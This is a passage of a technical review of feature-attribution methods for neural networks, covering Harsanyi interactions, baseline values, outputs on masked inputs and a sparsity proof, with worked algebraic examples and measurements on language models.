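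Lu proposes that a good replacement should carry no information about the class, so that the model's prediction given the replacement matches its prediction given nothing. In practice, Lu gives more weight to samples in which the replacement leaves the model uncertain. On five language tasks, this improved both random and conditional sampling according to three standard measures of faithfulness. However, those measures replace words with padding, which is itself a baseline, so a reader who doubts that padding represents absence has reason to doubt the scores.

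These criticisms address the wider family of methods. Herren and Hahn write about SHAP, and Lu's reference list contains no paper by Zhang's group. Their arguments also apply to the group's work because it hides variables in the same way. The program's own members have made the most direct statements about its baselines. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023) name defining baseline values and dividing an input into variables as the two "core challenges" for attribution methods based on game theory.

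### How the group detects a poor baseline

In the ICLR paper, Ren and colleagues judge a baseline by whether masking a variable with it removes every AND relationship that involves the variable without creating new ones. They argue that analysts should not judge a baseline by its appearance. Because networks work differently, a value that looks neutral may still affect a network, and one that looks strange may be harmless.

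One example is a network that recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If the baseline only blurs the forehead, masking it removes only part of the combined effect. The Harsanyi formula then assigns the remainder to the eyes and beak as an extra interaction, as though those two formed a pattern of their own. If the baseline is black, masking all three regions may draw a black line that the network responds to, also producing an extra interaction.

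The group makes this precise with a function that contains a single pattern,

f(x) = w ∏_{j∈S} (x_j − δ_j).

Setting any variable x_j to δ_j makes the product zero, so the δ_j are the natural baseline values. With these values, the Harsanyi formula gives one interaction among all the variables in S, but Ren and colleagues prove that it can give up to 2^m interactions if m of the baseline values are wrong. The extra interactions are of lower order, so one complicated pattern turns into many simpler ones.

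One worked example is f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input (3, 4). The correct baseline, (2, 3), gives only a joint effect of w. The baseline (1, 1) gives a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w for x_p and −3w for x_q, and a joint effect of 6w. The Shapley values change from w/2 each to −w for x_p and 0 for x_q. By the same test, (0, 0) is the correct baseline for x₁x₂, and (1, 1) splits its one pattern into four terms.

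Ren and colleagues also consider the product of five variables, all equal to 1. Setting every baseline to 0 gives a single effect of 1, while setting every baseline to 0.5 gives 32 terms of 1/32 each, including the constant.

The argument is convincing for functions written as products, because each factor has an obvious point at which it switches off. A trained network is not written in this form, so the group has to infer these points by assuming that the simplest explanation is correct.

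### How it learns a better one

Ren and colleagues define the optimal baseline as the one that produces the fewest salient interactions over a set of inputs:

b* = argmin_b Σ_x |Ω(x)|, where Ω(x) = {S : |I(S)| > τ}.

Here Ω(x) is the set of salient interactions for input x, computed with baseline b, and τ is the salience threshold. They justify this definition by Occam's razor.

Counting every interaction is impractical for more than a few variables, so they approximate. Since wrong baselines break high-order patterns into low-order ones, the procedure penalises the strength of low-order interactions. Even these are too numerous to list for an image. The researchers therefore sample small sets of variables and measure how much the output changes when one more variable joins,

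v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S) = Σ_{L⊆S} I(L ∪ {i}).

For a small set S, this change contains only low-order interactions. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the baseline values to shrink such changes. On the group's hardware, the procedure took about an hour for census data with 12 variables and nearly four hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

### What the experiments found

Nobody knows the correct baselines for a real network, so the group first tested the procedure on 100 artificial functions. It found the right values for at least 98% of the variables, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. The correct value was always 0 or 1, and a learned value counted as right if it came within 0.5. On a second set of functions, from earlier work by other researchers, accuracy was 87–92% across 61 of the 92 variables. The 31 left out included some that took part in several patterns with conflicting correct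 baselines, which seems likely to be common in trained networks.

Learned baselines also gave more accurate Shapley values on functions with known answers. They were right for 100% of the variables, compared with 83% for zero baselines, 73% for mean baselines and 66% for a conditional method. The results were less clear in a test with a decision tree for handwritten digits. In the main text, learned baselines scored 96.8% and the others about 93%, but in the supplement, which used a different rule for splitting the tree, all of them scored between 90.8% and 90.9%.

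For networks trained on census data, Ren and colleagues had no known correct attributions to check against. Zero and mean baselines gave attributions that conflicted with those of every other method tested. With learned baselines, occupation ranked above marital status as an influence on predicted income, which the group considers broadly consistent with life experience. That agreement is evidence only that the ranking seems plausible to people, since a faithful explanation of a flawed network might look implausible.

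In a further experiment, the group used adversarial images as the starting baselines and let the procedure adjust them. The baselines moved closer to the original images, but the distance fell much more for one digit network (from 2.33 to 0.43) than for a photograph network (from 1.19 to 1.11). The group regards this as a success because the procedure removed effects of the attack. However, while a baseline close to the original image may represent the absence of the attack, it can hardly represent the absence of the digit, because the digit is still visible in it.

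### Whether sparsity still counts as a discovery

If the group chooses a baseline because it produces few interactions, finding few interactions is partly a result of that choice. This objection comes from an analysis of the group's papers, not from a published critic. In the sparse-concepts paper, Ren and colleagues write that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network.

The artificial tests do not answer the objection, because their correct answers rest on the same principle. One of the group's examples is 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1). In the supplement to the ICLR paper, the group acknowledges that this can equally be written with three patterns, as 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, and chooses the two-pattern version by Occam's razor. That choice makes 1 the correct baseline for x₄. The high accuracy therefore shows that the procedure finds the simplest description, but not that this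 description is the true one.

For a single input, two baselines can give equally simple explanations. An example is the same function at (1, 1, 1, 0), with zero baselines for the first three variables. If the baseline for x₄ is 1, the two interactions are 3.2 for x₁ and x₂, and −1.5 for x₃ and x₄. If it is 0, there are still two interactions, but the −1.5 belongs to x₃ alone. Choosing between these baselines by simplicity requires looking at other inputs.

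Some ties remain across all inputs. The supplement gives the function

y = (a − 0.5)P + (a + 0.5)Q + f,

where P stands for (b − 3)(c + 2) and Q for (d − 3)(e + 2). Here a has two equally good baselines, 0.5 and −0.5. Working out the interactions shows what is at stake. With 0.5, the variables d and e form a pattern of their own, and b and c do not. With −0.5, it is the other way round. Both explanations contain four interactions and match the function exactly. The group reports that such multiple solutions affected very few variables in its experiments on real data.

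Any explanation also becomes trivially sparse if the baseline equals the input, because no interactions remain, as the x₁x₂ example showed. The group avoids this by learning a baseline over many inputs or, in the sparse-concepts paper, by keeping it close to a conventional starting value. These restrictions are sensible, but they come from a prior idea of how an absent variable should be represented, which the sparsity criterion was meant to replace.

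How much this damages the sparsity claim depends on the baselines used in the main experiments. According to the supplement to the sparse-concepts paper, the group learned baselines to increase sparsity in that study, starting from the mean for tables and text and from zero for digits. In the experiment on television news data, each baseline value could move by at most a tenth of the variable's standard deviation. Learned baselines produced fewer strong interactions there than mean baselines, but adjusting ten numbers within such a narrow range is unlikely to make a thousand unrelated effects disappear. The later division of outputs into AND and OR parts gives an optimiser far more freedom.

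Other experiments used no learned baselines. Li and Zhang, for example, found sparse interactions with conventional baselines. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), the group's paper on a network designed to compute exact Shapley values, likewise uses means for tables and zeros for digits to calculate interactions in a trained network. Circularity therefore cannot explain all of the sparsity the group has reported. These experiments support a claim about a network together with a baseline. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), a version of the group's sparsity proof, likewise defines interactions relative to a given set of baseline values.

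Changing the baseline is more likely to change which interactions are salient than to change the finding that there are few of them. Two baselines can both give sparse explanations that contain different interactions. The group's results suggest that this happens in practice, since mean baselines on census data gave Shapley values that conflicted with those from learned baselines. Shapley values are sums of shares of interactions, so if they differ, the interactions must differ too. Yet the group's studies of sparsity in tabular data mostly use the mean, or values very close to it, as the baseline.

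The choice of baseline can also change the order of the interactions. In the five-variable product, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 replaced one fifth-order interaction with terms of every order. This matters because the group associates low-order interactions with good generalisation and high-order ones with overfitting, yet its procedure for learning baselines deliberately suppresses low-order interactions. Computing interactions for the same networks and inputs under several baselines would show how many salient sets the baselines share and whether the trends in order persist. Repeating the baseline learning on untrained networks would show how much sparsity the procedure can produce without learned patterns.

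## Whether outputs on masked inputs can be trusted

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, masked inputs would be out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the network was trained on. A network learns from complete photographs and sentences, so its training does not directly constrain its output for a sentence in which a fixed vector has replaced seven words out of ten.

Most masked samples are incomplete in this way. With ten variables, 968 of the 1,024 samples hide at least three. The formula for I(S) also masks every variable outside S, so the effect of a pair depends on four outputs, each with at least eight of the ten variables hidden. The unmasked input is used in only one of the 1,023 effects, the one for all ten variables. The low-order AND interactions, which the group considers the most generalisable, therefore depend entirely on the most heavily masked samples. Low-order OR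 interactions depend instead on the least masked samples, since the OR effect of a single variable is the change in output from masking that variable alone. These points follow from the group's formulas, and no published critic makes them.

### Two functions that agree on all the data

If x₁ always equals x₂ in the training data, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)² give the same output on every training example and on any new input where x₁ = x₂. The table gives the explanation of each function at the input (1, 1) with baseline 0.

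| Variables kept | Masked input | Output of x₁ | Effect | Output of x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)² | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −200 |

Both explanations match their functions exactly. The problem comes from the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur, rather than from the baseline value, since zero may be an ordinary value for each variable. Changing the baseline to 0.5 for both variables shrinks the second function's effects to 25.5, 25 and −50, still far from the first function's 0.5, 0 and 0.

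Training cannot correct the difference. If the 100 were a trainable parameter c, the term c(x₁ − x₂)² would be zero on every training example, so every value of c would fit the data equally well. Without a separate penalty on large parameters, c would keep its random starting value, and that value would appear in the explanation as a strong interaction.

Both functions have Shapley values of 1 and 0, because the three large effects cancel when the pair's −200 is divided equally. In this case, all the extra detail that interactions provide concerns inputs that never occur.

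### What happens when researchers remove inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 image network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while new networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

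Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of attribution methods. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, as they acknowledge, so it can't repair an explanation of the original one.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random result but explained it differently. They argue that removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves those with strongly negative scores, which may also show the object, and that the retrained network learns from them. Their own test keeps the highest-scoring pixels and retrains only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the training data. Under this test, integrated gradients, an attribution method,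 clearly beat a random ranking on three small datasets and on ResNet-50, but barely did so on a Swin transformer. These results are more favourable to attribution methods, but Cai and colleagues accept that masking shifts the input distribution.

Removing parts of an image can also push a network towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, where they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50. With a quarter of each image missing, the network's predictions were already largely unrelated to the original class. With half missing, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

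The bias also affected LIME, a popular method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different mask colours, and the regions it ranked highest for the ResNet agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. When they tested the explanations by removing the top-ranked regions, the network's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own explanation, another network's or a random one.

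These results concern masking methods in general, and none of the experiments computed Harsanyi interactions. But they suggest how a false interaction could arise, since several masks together may form a shape that the network responds to. Zhang's group usually masks less of an image than Jain and colleagues did. For ImageNet networks, *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* divided a layer of internal features into 49 patches and masked at most ten, or about a fifth. It also used learned baseline vectors instead of black pixels. This may well reduce the bias, but the ten patches were those with the highest importance scores, and the figures for black squares cannot show how much bias remains.

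### What a correction to the outputs can repair

The newest evidence suggests part of the problem is easy to fix. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied models for medical images, exam questions and tables. In one brain scan, a model correctly detected a tumour but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They measured such bias by comparing how often a model predicted each class on masked and complete inputs, with a score of zero meaning no difference.

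They then fitted a linear correction to the model's output scores without changing the model itself. This often worked at least as well as retraining on masked inputs. On one tabular dataset, the correction reduced the bias score from 0.10 to about 0.00002, whereas a feature of the model designed to handle missing values had raised it to 0.21. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the outputs and need not indicate a deep flaw in what the model has learned.

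The correction can give masked predictions sensible class frequencies, but it helps less with computing interactions. It replaces the list of class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. In the Harsanyi formula for those scores, b cancels out and W only rescales and mixes the effects already present, so a false interaction will usually survive in some form. This follows from the algebra, and Sridhar and colleagues don't make the point themselves. They also fitted separate corrections for different amounts of masking, which could change the interactions more, but they evaluated the results with LIME and SHAP.

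### Training a network to expect masks

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) first concede to defenders of masking that when an analyst replaces some words and a single trained network's output changes, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. Whether another network would have handled the replacement better is a separate question.

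Hase and colleagues object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but the network's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on the random seed and the designer's settings. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data, yet every word's importance score depends on the model's output for that symbol. The parameter c in the earlier example is in the same position.

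As a remedy, they added a second copy of every text to the training batches, with the same label but 50–95% of the words removed at random. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to word removal. In the x₁ = x₂ example, suppose the training data included copies of (1, 1) with either variable masked, still labelled 1. With everything else fixed, a least-squares fit would set c to 0.5, whatever its starting value. The effects at (1, 1) would then be 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which at least come from the data.

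Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit for images. Training a ResNet on images with half their patches removed made it much less likely to change its prediction when they masked parts of an image. But results from a network trained this way are evidence only about that network, which may use its inputs differently from an ordinary network with similar accuracy.

In the sparse-concepts paper from Zhang's group, networks that differed only in their random starting parameters had noticeably different interactions. The argument by Hase and colleagues suggests that some of this difference may concern only the networks' outputs on masked inputs, which training did not constrain. This is a conjecture, but Zhang's group could test it by comparing pairs of networks trained with and without masked examples.

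### The group's replies

The group's view that a strange-looking baseline can be harmless is also relevant to masked inputs as a whole. In their paper on baselines, Ren and colleagues report that white noise triggered far fewer salient interactions than normal images did, which they offer as evidence that these interactions respond to real content. This shows that unfamiliarity alone doesn't always create interactions. But white noise has no large shapes, while masked patches have edges and corners, and shapes of that kind seemed to mislead the ResNet.

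A stronger reply comes from the sparsity theorem, in which Ren and colleagues make sensible behaviour on masked inputs a condition. Let ū(m) be the average of u(T) over all masked samples that keep m variables. The theorem assumes that

- interactions above some order M, smaller than n, are zero;
- ū(m) never falls as m increases;
- ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p.

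Under the third condition, average confidence may decline as the analyst hides more of the input, but must not collapse. Ren and colleagues argue that sparse interactions result from tasks that require smooth inference on partly hidden inputs. They consider such tasks common because real objects often block one another from view. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, a 2025 paper from the group, repeats the argument that a well-trained network "should not yield a significantly low confidence score on masked samples". The 2026 study of fine-tuned language models, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, uses the same conditions.

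The theorem's conditions exclude the function x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)². Its average output is 100.5 with one variable kept but 1 with both, which violates the second condition. The theorem therefore does not cover networks that behave this erratically.

But the second and third conditions restrict only averages, in which large errors can cancel. The function x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) also equals x₁ on all the training data. At (1, 1) with baseline 0, it gives 101 when only x₁ is kept and −100 when only x₂ is kept. These outputs average 0.5, the same as for the function x₁. All three conditions hold, with M = 1 and p = 1, yet the effects are 101, −100 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and 0. This time the Shapley values differ as well. The counterexample comes from analyzing the theorem's conditions, not from a published objection.

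Real networks may not meet the theorem's conditions. If they do, the theorem supports a claim about the number of salient interactions. Those particular interactions can explain what training taught the network only if the network learned them from its data, and the theorem doesn't show that it did. Experience with natural occlusion offers only partial reassurance because, unlike a parked car that hides a cyclist's legs, a baseline vector inserted into a network's internal features is not a familiar object.

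### Models that may cope better with missing parts

Some architectures let the analyst remove part of an input instead of covering it. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could drop some of them. The model's predictions then stayed related to the original class even with much of the image gone, and there was no mask colour to affect the LIME explanations. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, a 2025 study, also recommends dropping patches to avoid missingness bias.

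The 2026 results are less encouraging. When Sridhar and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to ignore masked patches, its bias score on one medical-imaging dataset fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, while their linear correction reduced it to 0.009. Dropping patches removes the mask's strange content, but the few remaining patches can still be an unusual input.

Outputs on masked inputs are easier to defend for models trained to fill in hidden words, such as BERT, or hidden image patches, because their training included incomplete inputs. This defence is strongest when the analyst masks about as much of the input as the training did, and in the same way. It is weak for samples with only one or two words left, which are needed to compute low-order AND interactions.

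It also doesn't cover most of the language models in the group's recent work, which learned to predict the next word from complete text. One of the models in the pruning study was LLaMA-3.1-8B. Sridhar and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of that model. Even after they trained it on masked text, its bias scores on two sets of medical questions were 0.17 and 0.15. They masked with a placeholder word, so the scores may not apply to the group's baseline embeddings, but how well a language model handles missing words clearly needs to be tested.

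If a model has been shown to handle masked inputs well, an analyst can reasonably use interactions to study which evidence it relies on when other evidence is missing. That finding can't be extended to a model trained differently, and it doesn't mean the interactions describe how the model processes the complete input.

### True to the model or true to the data

The most direct defence of masking is that an explanation should describe the function a network computes, including where there are no data. On this view, the second function in the table really does output 101 at (1, 0), and an explanation that left this out would be incomplete. Researchers have debated the same issue for Shapley values under a phrase from the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

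An explanation method that is true to the model changes some variables without regard to the others, which shows what the function depends on. One that is true to the data uses conditional sampling, so the masked variables take only values that fit the unmasked ones. Zhang's group normally takes the first approach, using fixed baselines. The second approach avoids impossible inputs, but it can miss differences between functions. If x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, it gives x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)² the same explanation, because the two functions are equal on every input it samples.

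The case for staying true to the data is strongest when the aim is to learn about the world. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) consider two variables that record one quantity in different units, so that X₁ = 2X₂. The formulas 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then always give the same prediction. At the input (2, 1), where both give 21, Shapley values that ignore the link between the variables are 20 and 1 for the first formula but 2 and 19 for the second. Someone looking for the causes of a disease would be misled if the ranking of two risk factors depended on which formula the model used.

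Staying true to the data also has a drawback, because the analyst must estimate which values occur together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 10x₂ and a dataset of 100 cases with one outlier at (5, 1). No other case has x₁ = 5, so an estimate based on matching cases predicts an output of 10 whenever x₁ = 5. The Shapley value of x₁ is then about 5, although x₁ has no influence on the model and is independent of x₂. The same estimates give interaction effects of about 10 for x₁, 10 for x₂ and −10 for the pair, instead of a single effect of 10 for x₂. Few real datasets contain enough cases to match every combination of ten words or patches.

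The 2020 paper concludes that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Later work has not settled on one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 text on detecting changes in a model's behaviour, considers both useful, the first for sparse models and the second for models with highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

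Cai and colleagues use the quadratic term from the x₁ = x₂ example, (x₁ − x₂)². At (1, 1) with baseline 0, integrated gradients assigns zero to both variables, which they regard as a failure because both influence the outcome. They are right if the variables can vary separately, but if the variables are always equal, the term never affects a prediction and zero is a reasonable answer.

The defence therefore works well for some purposes. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from duplicate sensors, an engineer needs to know what the model outputs when one sensor fails and reads zero, and 101 is the correct and alarming answer. The defence also works for anyone testing how a model reacts to damaged or deliberately altered inputs, provided that the masks resemble the expected damage. It also holds fully for universal matching.

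It is much less useful to a loan applicant who asks why a model refused a complete and ordinary application, or to a researcher who wants to know what a network learned. Both functions in the table give the same answers on every real case, yet one explanation has a single effect of 1 and the other has effects in the hundreds. The group's claim that salient interactions are the patterns behind a network's ordinary decisions therefore needs evidence that the outputs on masked samples reflect learned behaviour. Its tests of transfer between inputs provide some, because random responses to masks would be unlikely to recur across a class, but a systematic response to the masks could also recur, as the ResNet's repeated crossword predictions did.

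Masking can even help someone deceive an auditor. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier research in which a developer hides a model's use of race or gender by building it so that it can discriminate against real applicants but not on the artificial, masked inputs that the explanation method creates.

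## Whether the sparsity proof holds for real networks

Even if a network responds sensibly to every masked sample, reproducing its outputs could still take hundreds of interactions. The group's theoretical reason for expecting only a few is a proof that Ren and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024. It puts an upper limit on the number of salient Harsanyi interactions for any network and input that meet three conditions. Because the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, Ren and colleagues call the emergence of such interactions "a universal phenomenon for various networks trained for different tasks".

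That description combines a mathematical claim, that the conditions lead to few salient interactions, with an empirical one, that trained networks meet the conditions. A reader can check the mathematics on paper, but the empirical claim requires measurements and could be false for large models even if the theorem is correct.

### The three conditions

The sparsity proof assumes the three conditions discussed earlier in connection with masked inputs. The order limit requires every interaction among more than M variables to be zero. Monotonicity means that the average output ū(m) never falls as the number m of unmasked variables rises. The polynomial condition is ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) for m′ ≤ m, where a larger constant p allows the average output to fall faster as more variables are masked. Halving the number of unmasked variables must preserve at least half the average output if p is 1, a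 quarter if p is 2, and about a thousandth if p is 10.

The paper's abstract states a stronger condition than the order limit, that all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. This condition implies the order limit because I(S) is the sum of the Taylor expansion terms that involve every variable in S and no others. If S has more than M variables, all those terms have a degree above M and are therefore zero. Few real networks can meet the stronger condition, since a smooth function that meets it everywhere is a polynomial. But the proof needs only the order limit, as Ren and colleagues point out.

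They defend the order limit by arguing that a pattern that vanishes when any one of 100 variables is missing would be overfitted, and that networks don't commonly learn such patterns. For monotonicity, they accept that restoring a single variable can lower a network's score, but argue that averages over many masked samples are much more stable. They illustrate this with the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃, with two further variables that have no effect. They report that its average output rises from 1 when two variables are kept to 1.8 when three are kept. The second figure should be 1.9, but the average still rises.

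This is an easy case because every effect in the function is positive, so the average cannot fall. The average does fall for the invented review "not good", where the output for positive sentiment averages 0 with no words, 0.75 with one and −1.5 with both. Explaining the negative class reverses the signs and gives 0, −0.75 and 1.5, which also breaks monotonicity.

### From average outputs to a number of interactions

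The proof first adds up the effects of all interactions of order k to get a net effect A(k). Universal matching then links the net effects to the average outputs:

ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] A(k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The fraction is the probability that a given set of k variables is still complete when the analyst keeps m variables at random. In "not good", A(1) is 1.5, and each word has a one-in-two chance of being the one kept, so ū(1) is 0.75.

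The average ū(m) is zero when no variables are kept, so monotonicity means it is never negative. Setting m′ = 1 in the polynomial condition gives ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1), so no average can exceed n^p ū(1).

Theorem 2 turns this into a statement about net effects. Ren and colleagues divide A(k) by ū(1) and write the result in base n, much as 352 is 3 × 10² + 5 × 10 + 2. They merge the higher terms into one, which gives

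A(k) = (λ^(k) n^(p+δ) + a_{⌊p⌋−1}^(k) n^(⌊p⌋−1) + … + a_0^(k)) ū(1),

where ⌊p⌋ is p rounded down and λ^(k) lies between −1 and 1. Any number can take this form, so the substance of the theorem is its limit on δ, the amount by which the exponent exceeds p. The same δ applies to every order.

That limit depends on another quantity, λ, a weighted sum of the λ^(k):

λ = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m₀, k) / C(n, k)] λ^(k).

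The proof shows that λ is nonzero for some m₀ between n − M and n. If λ is positive and the smaller terms are ignored, the upper bound on the averages gives n^δ ≤ 1/λ. The net effect of each order can therefore grow no faster than about n^p when λ is close to 1, but the limit is loose when λ is close to zero.

Theorem 3 moves from net effects to a count. It uses the cancellation ratio η^(k), which is the sum of all effects of order k divided by the sum of their absolute values. The two single-word effects in "not good" are −0.5 and 2, so their net effect is 1.5, their total strength is 2.5 and η^(1) is 0.6. If R^(k) is the number of order-k interactions with a strength of at least τ, then

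R^(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η^(k)|).

Substituting the expression for A(k) gives a limit that grows like n^(p+δ) / (τ |η^(k)|), whereas the number of possible interactions of order k is C(n, k). On the paper's project page, Ren and colleagues make the conclusion conditional on η^(k) not being extremely small. In the paper, they treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case. The limit is then much higher, but they argue that it stays well below C(n, k) unless η^(k) is exponentially small.

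### Measurements on three language models

To test whether real networks meet the conditions, Ren and colleagues ran OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Each model predicted the next word of a text at least 30 words long. They used ten meaningful words as the input variables and left the rest unmasked. They set M to 9 and counted an interaction as salient if it reached 5% of the strongest one.

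| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that satisfied monotonicity | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient interactions, monotonic sentences | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions, other sentences | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Salient interactions up to order 9, for comparison with the bound | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

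Ten variables have only 1,024 possible sets, including the empty one, so both the counts and the bounds are fairly small. The last two rows appear to cover only the monotonic sentences, because their counts are slightly below those for monotonic sentences and too low to be averages over all sentences. A five-layer network trained on the television news data gave similar results, with 54.4 salient interactions against a bound of 229.1, although the threshold there was 10% of the strongest effect. The count varied a great deal between inputs, and for OPT-1.3B its standard deviation was 52.4, almost twice the average.

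The 10–15% of sentences that broke monotonicity also had sparse interactions, though about 1.5 to 2 times as many as the others. Ren and colleagues attribute the violations to incomplete training on very diverse text and restrict the theory to well-trained networks. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove sparsity for every input.

The researchers' choice of sentences probably raised the monotonicity figures. They discarded sentences on which a model predicted a word such as "the", and those on which restoring all ten words raised the log-odds by less than a set amount (1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B). Every remaining sentence therefore had a final average well above the starting value of zero. The percentages apply only to fairly confident predictions of meaningful words, not to "input samples" in general. This reservation is the report's own, based on the paper's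 appendix, and not a published criticism.

The evidence for the order limit is less direct. With n = 10 and M = 9, the limit excludes only one of the 1,023 non-empty sets, the one containing all ten words. Ren and colleagues show that high-order effects in these models are usually close to zero. But the theorem concerns only Harsanyi interactions, and for that measurement they extracted AND and OR interactions together, after removing what they took to be noise from the outputs. They also removed noise before counting interactions for the table, using a procedure that favours sparse results.

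### What the bound adds to a direct count

No one outside the group appears to have published a challenge or correction to the proof, so the objections here come from working through its steps. The algebra is sound, but the bound on the number of interactions is less informative than it seems.

Since η^(k) is the net effect divided by the total absolute effect, dividing the net effect by η^(k) simply gives back the total. Theorem 3 therefore reduces to

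R^(k) ≤ (1/τ) Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|.

The proof in the paper's appendix includes this expression as an intermediate step. It starts from the total absolute effect, drops the effects below τ, and replaces each remaining one with τ. The same reasoning shows that if the people in a room have £100 between them, at most 20 can have £5 or more. This reasoning works for any list of numbers and uses none of the three conditions.

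The bound also cannot predict a count in advance, because calculating η^(k) requires the individual effects, and an analyst who has those can count the salient ones directly. By the theorem's formula, the average bound of 197.8 for OPT-1.3B means that the absolute effects added up to about 9.9 times the strongest effect (197.8 × 0.05). If all 1,023 interactions had been equally strong, the total would have been 1,023 times the strongest effect and the bound 20,460. The small bounds in the table are therefore evidence that effects are concentrated in a few interactions, but the counts already provide the same evidence.

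The remaining claim is about growth. Suppose that p, λ, the cancellation ratios and the ratio of ū(1) to τ all stay roughly constant as the number of variables increases. For p = 1.18, doubling the variables from ten to twenty would then multiply the limit for each order by about 2.3, while the number of possible interactions would rise from about a thousand to over a million. This would be a substantial result, and it does depend on the polynomial condition.

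However, all the language-model tests used ten variables, so they show nothing about growth as the number of variables increases. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels and found that interactions stayed sparse, but this changed the size of the variables, not their number. They also note that an analyst can estimate ū(m) and p from a random selection of masked samples. Researchers could therefore test monotonicity and the polynomial condition on inputs with hundreds of variables, where a full calculation is impossible. The cancellation ratios would be harder to estimate because they depend on individual effects.

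The role of M also depends on how it grows with n. If M stays at 3 while n rises to 100, the order limit alone leaves at most 166,750 possible interactions out of about 10³⁰, so the other two conditions are hardly needed. In the language-model tests, M is always one less than n, so the order limit excludes almost nothing and sparsity depends on the other two conditions.

### Meeting the conditions without being sparse

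The other two conditions are not strong enough for that. They stop the average output from falling or rising too steeply, but they allow it to wobble, and a small wobble can correspond to a very large number of interactions. Turning the formula for ū(m) around shows why:

A(k) = C(n, k) Σ_{m=0}^{k} (−1)^(k−m) C(k, m) ū(m).

Because the signs alternate, the net effect of a high order depends on small irregularities in the average outputs, which the formula multiplies by large numbers.

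In a hypothetical example with ten variables, the output is the number of variables the analyst keeps, plus 0.18 if an odd number of the first nine are kept. The average output rises with each additional variable kept, from none to all ten: 0, 1.16, 2.04, 3.13, 4.07, 5.09, 6.11, 7.05, 8.14, 9.02 and 10.18. The polynomial condition holds with p = 1.18, the average that Ren and colleagues measured for two of their language models. The order limit holds with M = 9, as in their tests.

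| Order | Number of non-zero interactions | Effect of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.18 (nine variables) or 1 (the tenth) |
| 2 | 36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 126 | −1.44 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 84 | −5.76 |
| 7 | 36 | 11.52 |
| 8 | 9 | −23.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 46.08 |
| 10 | 0 | none |

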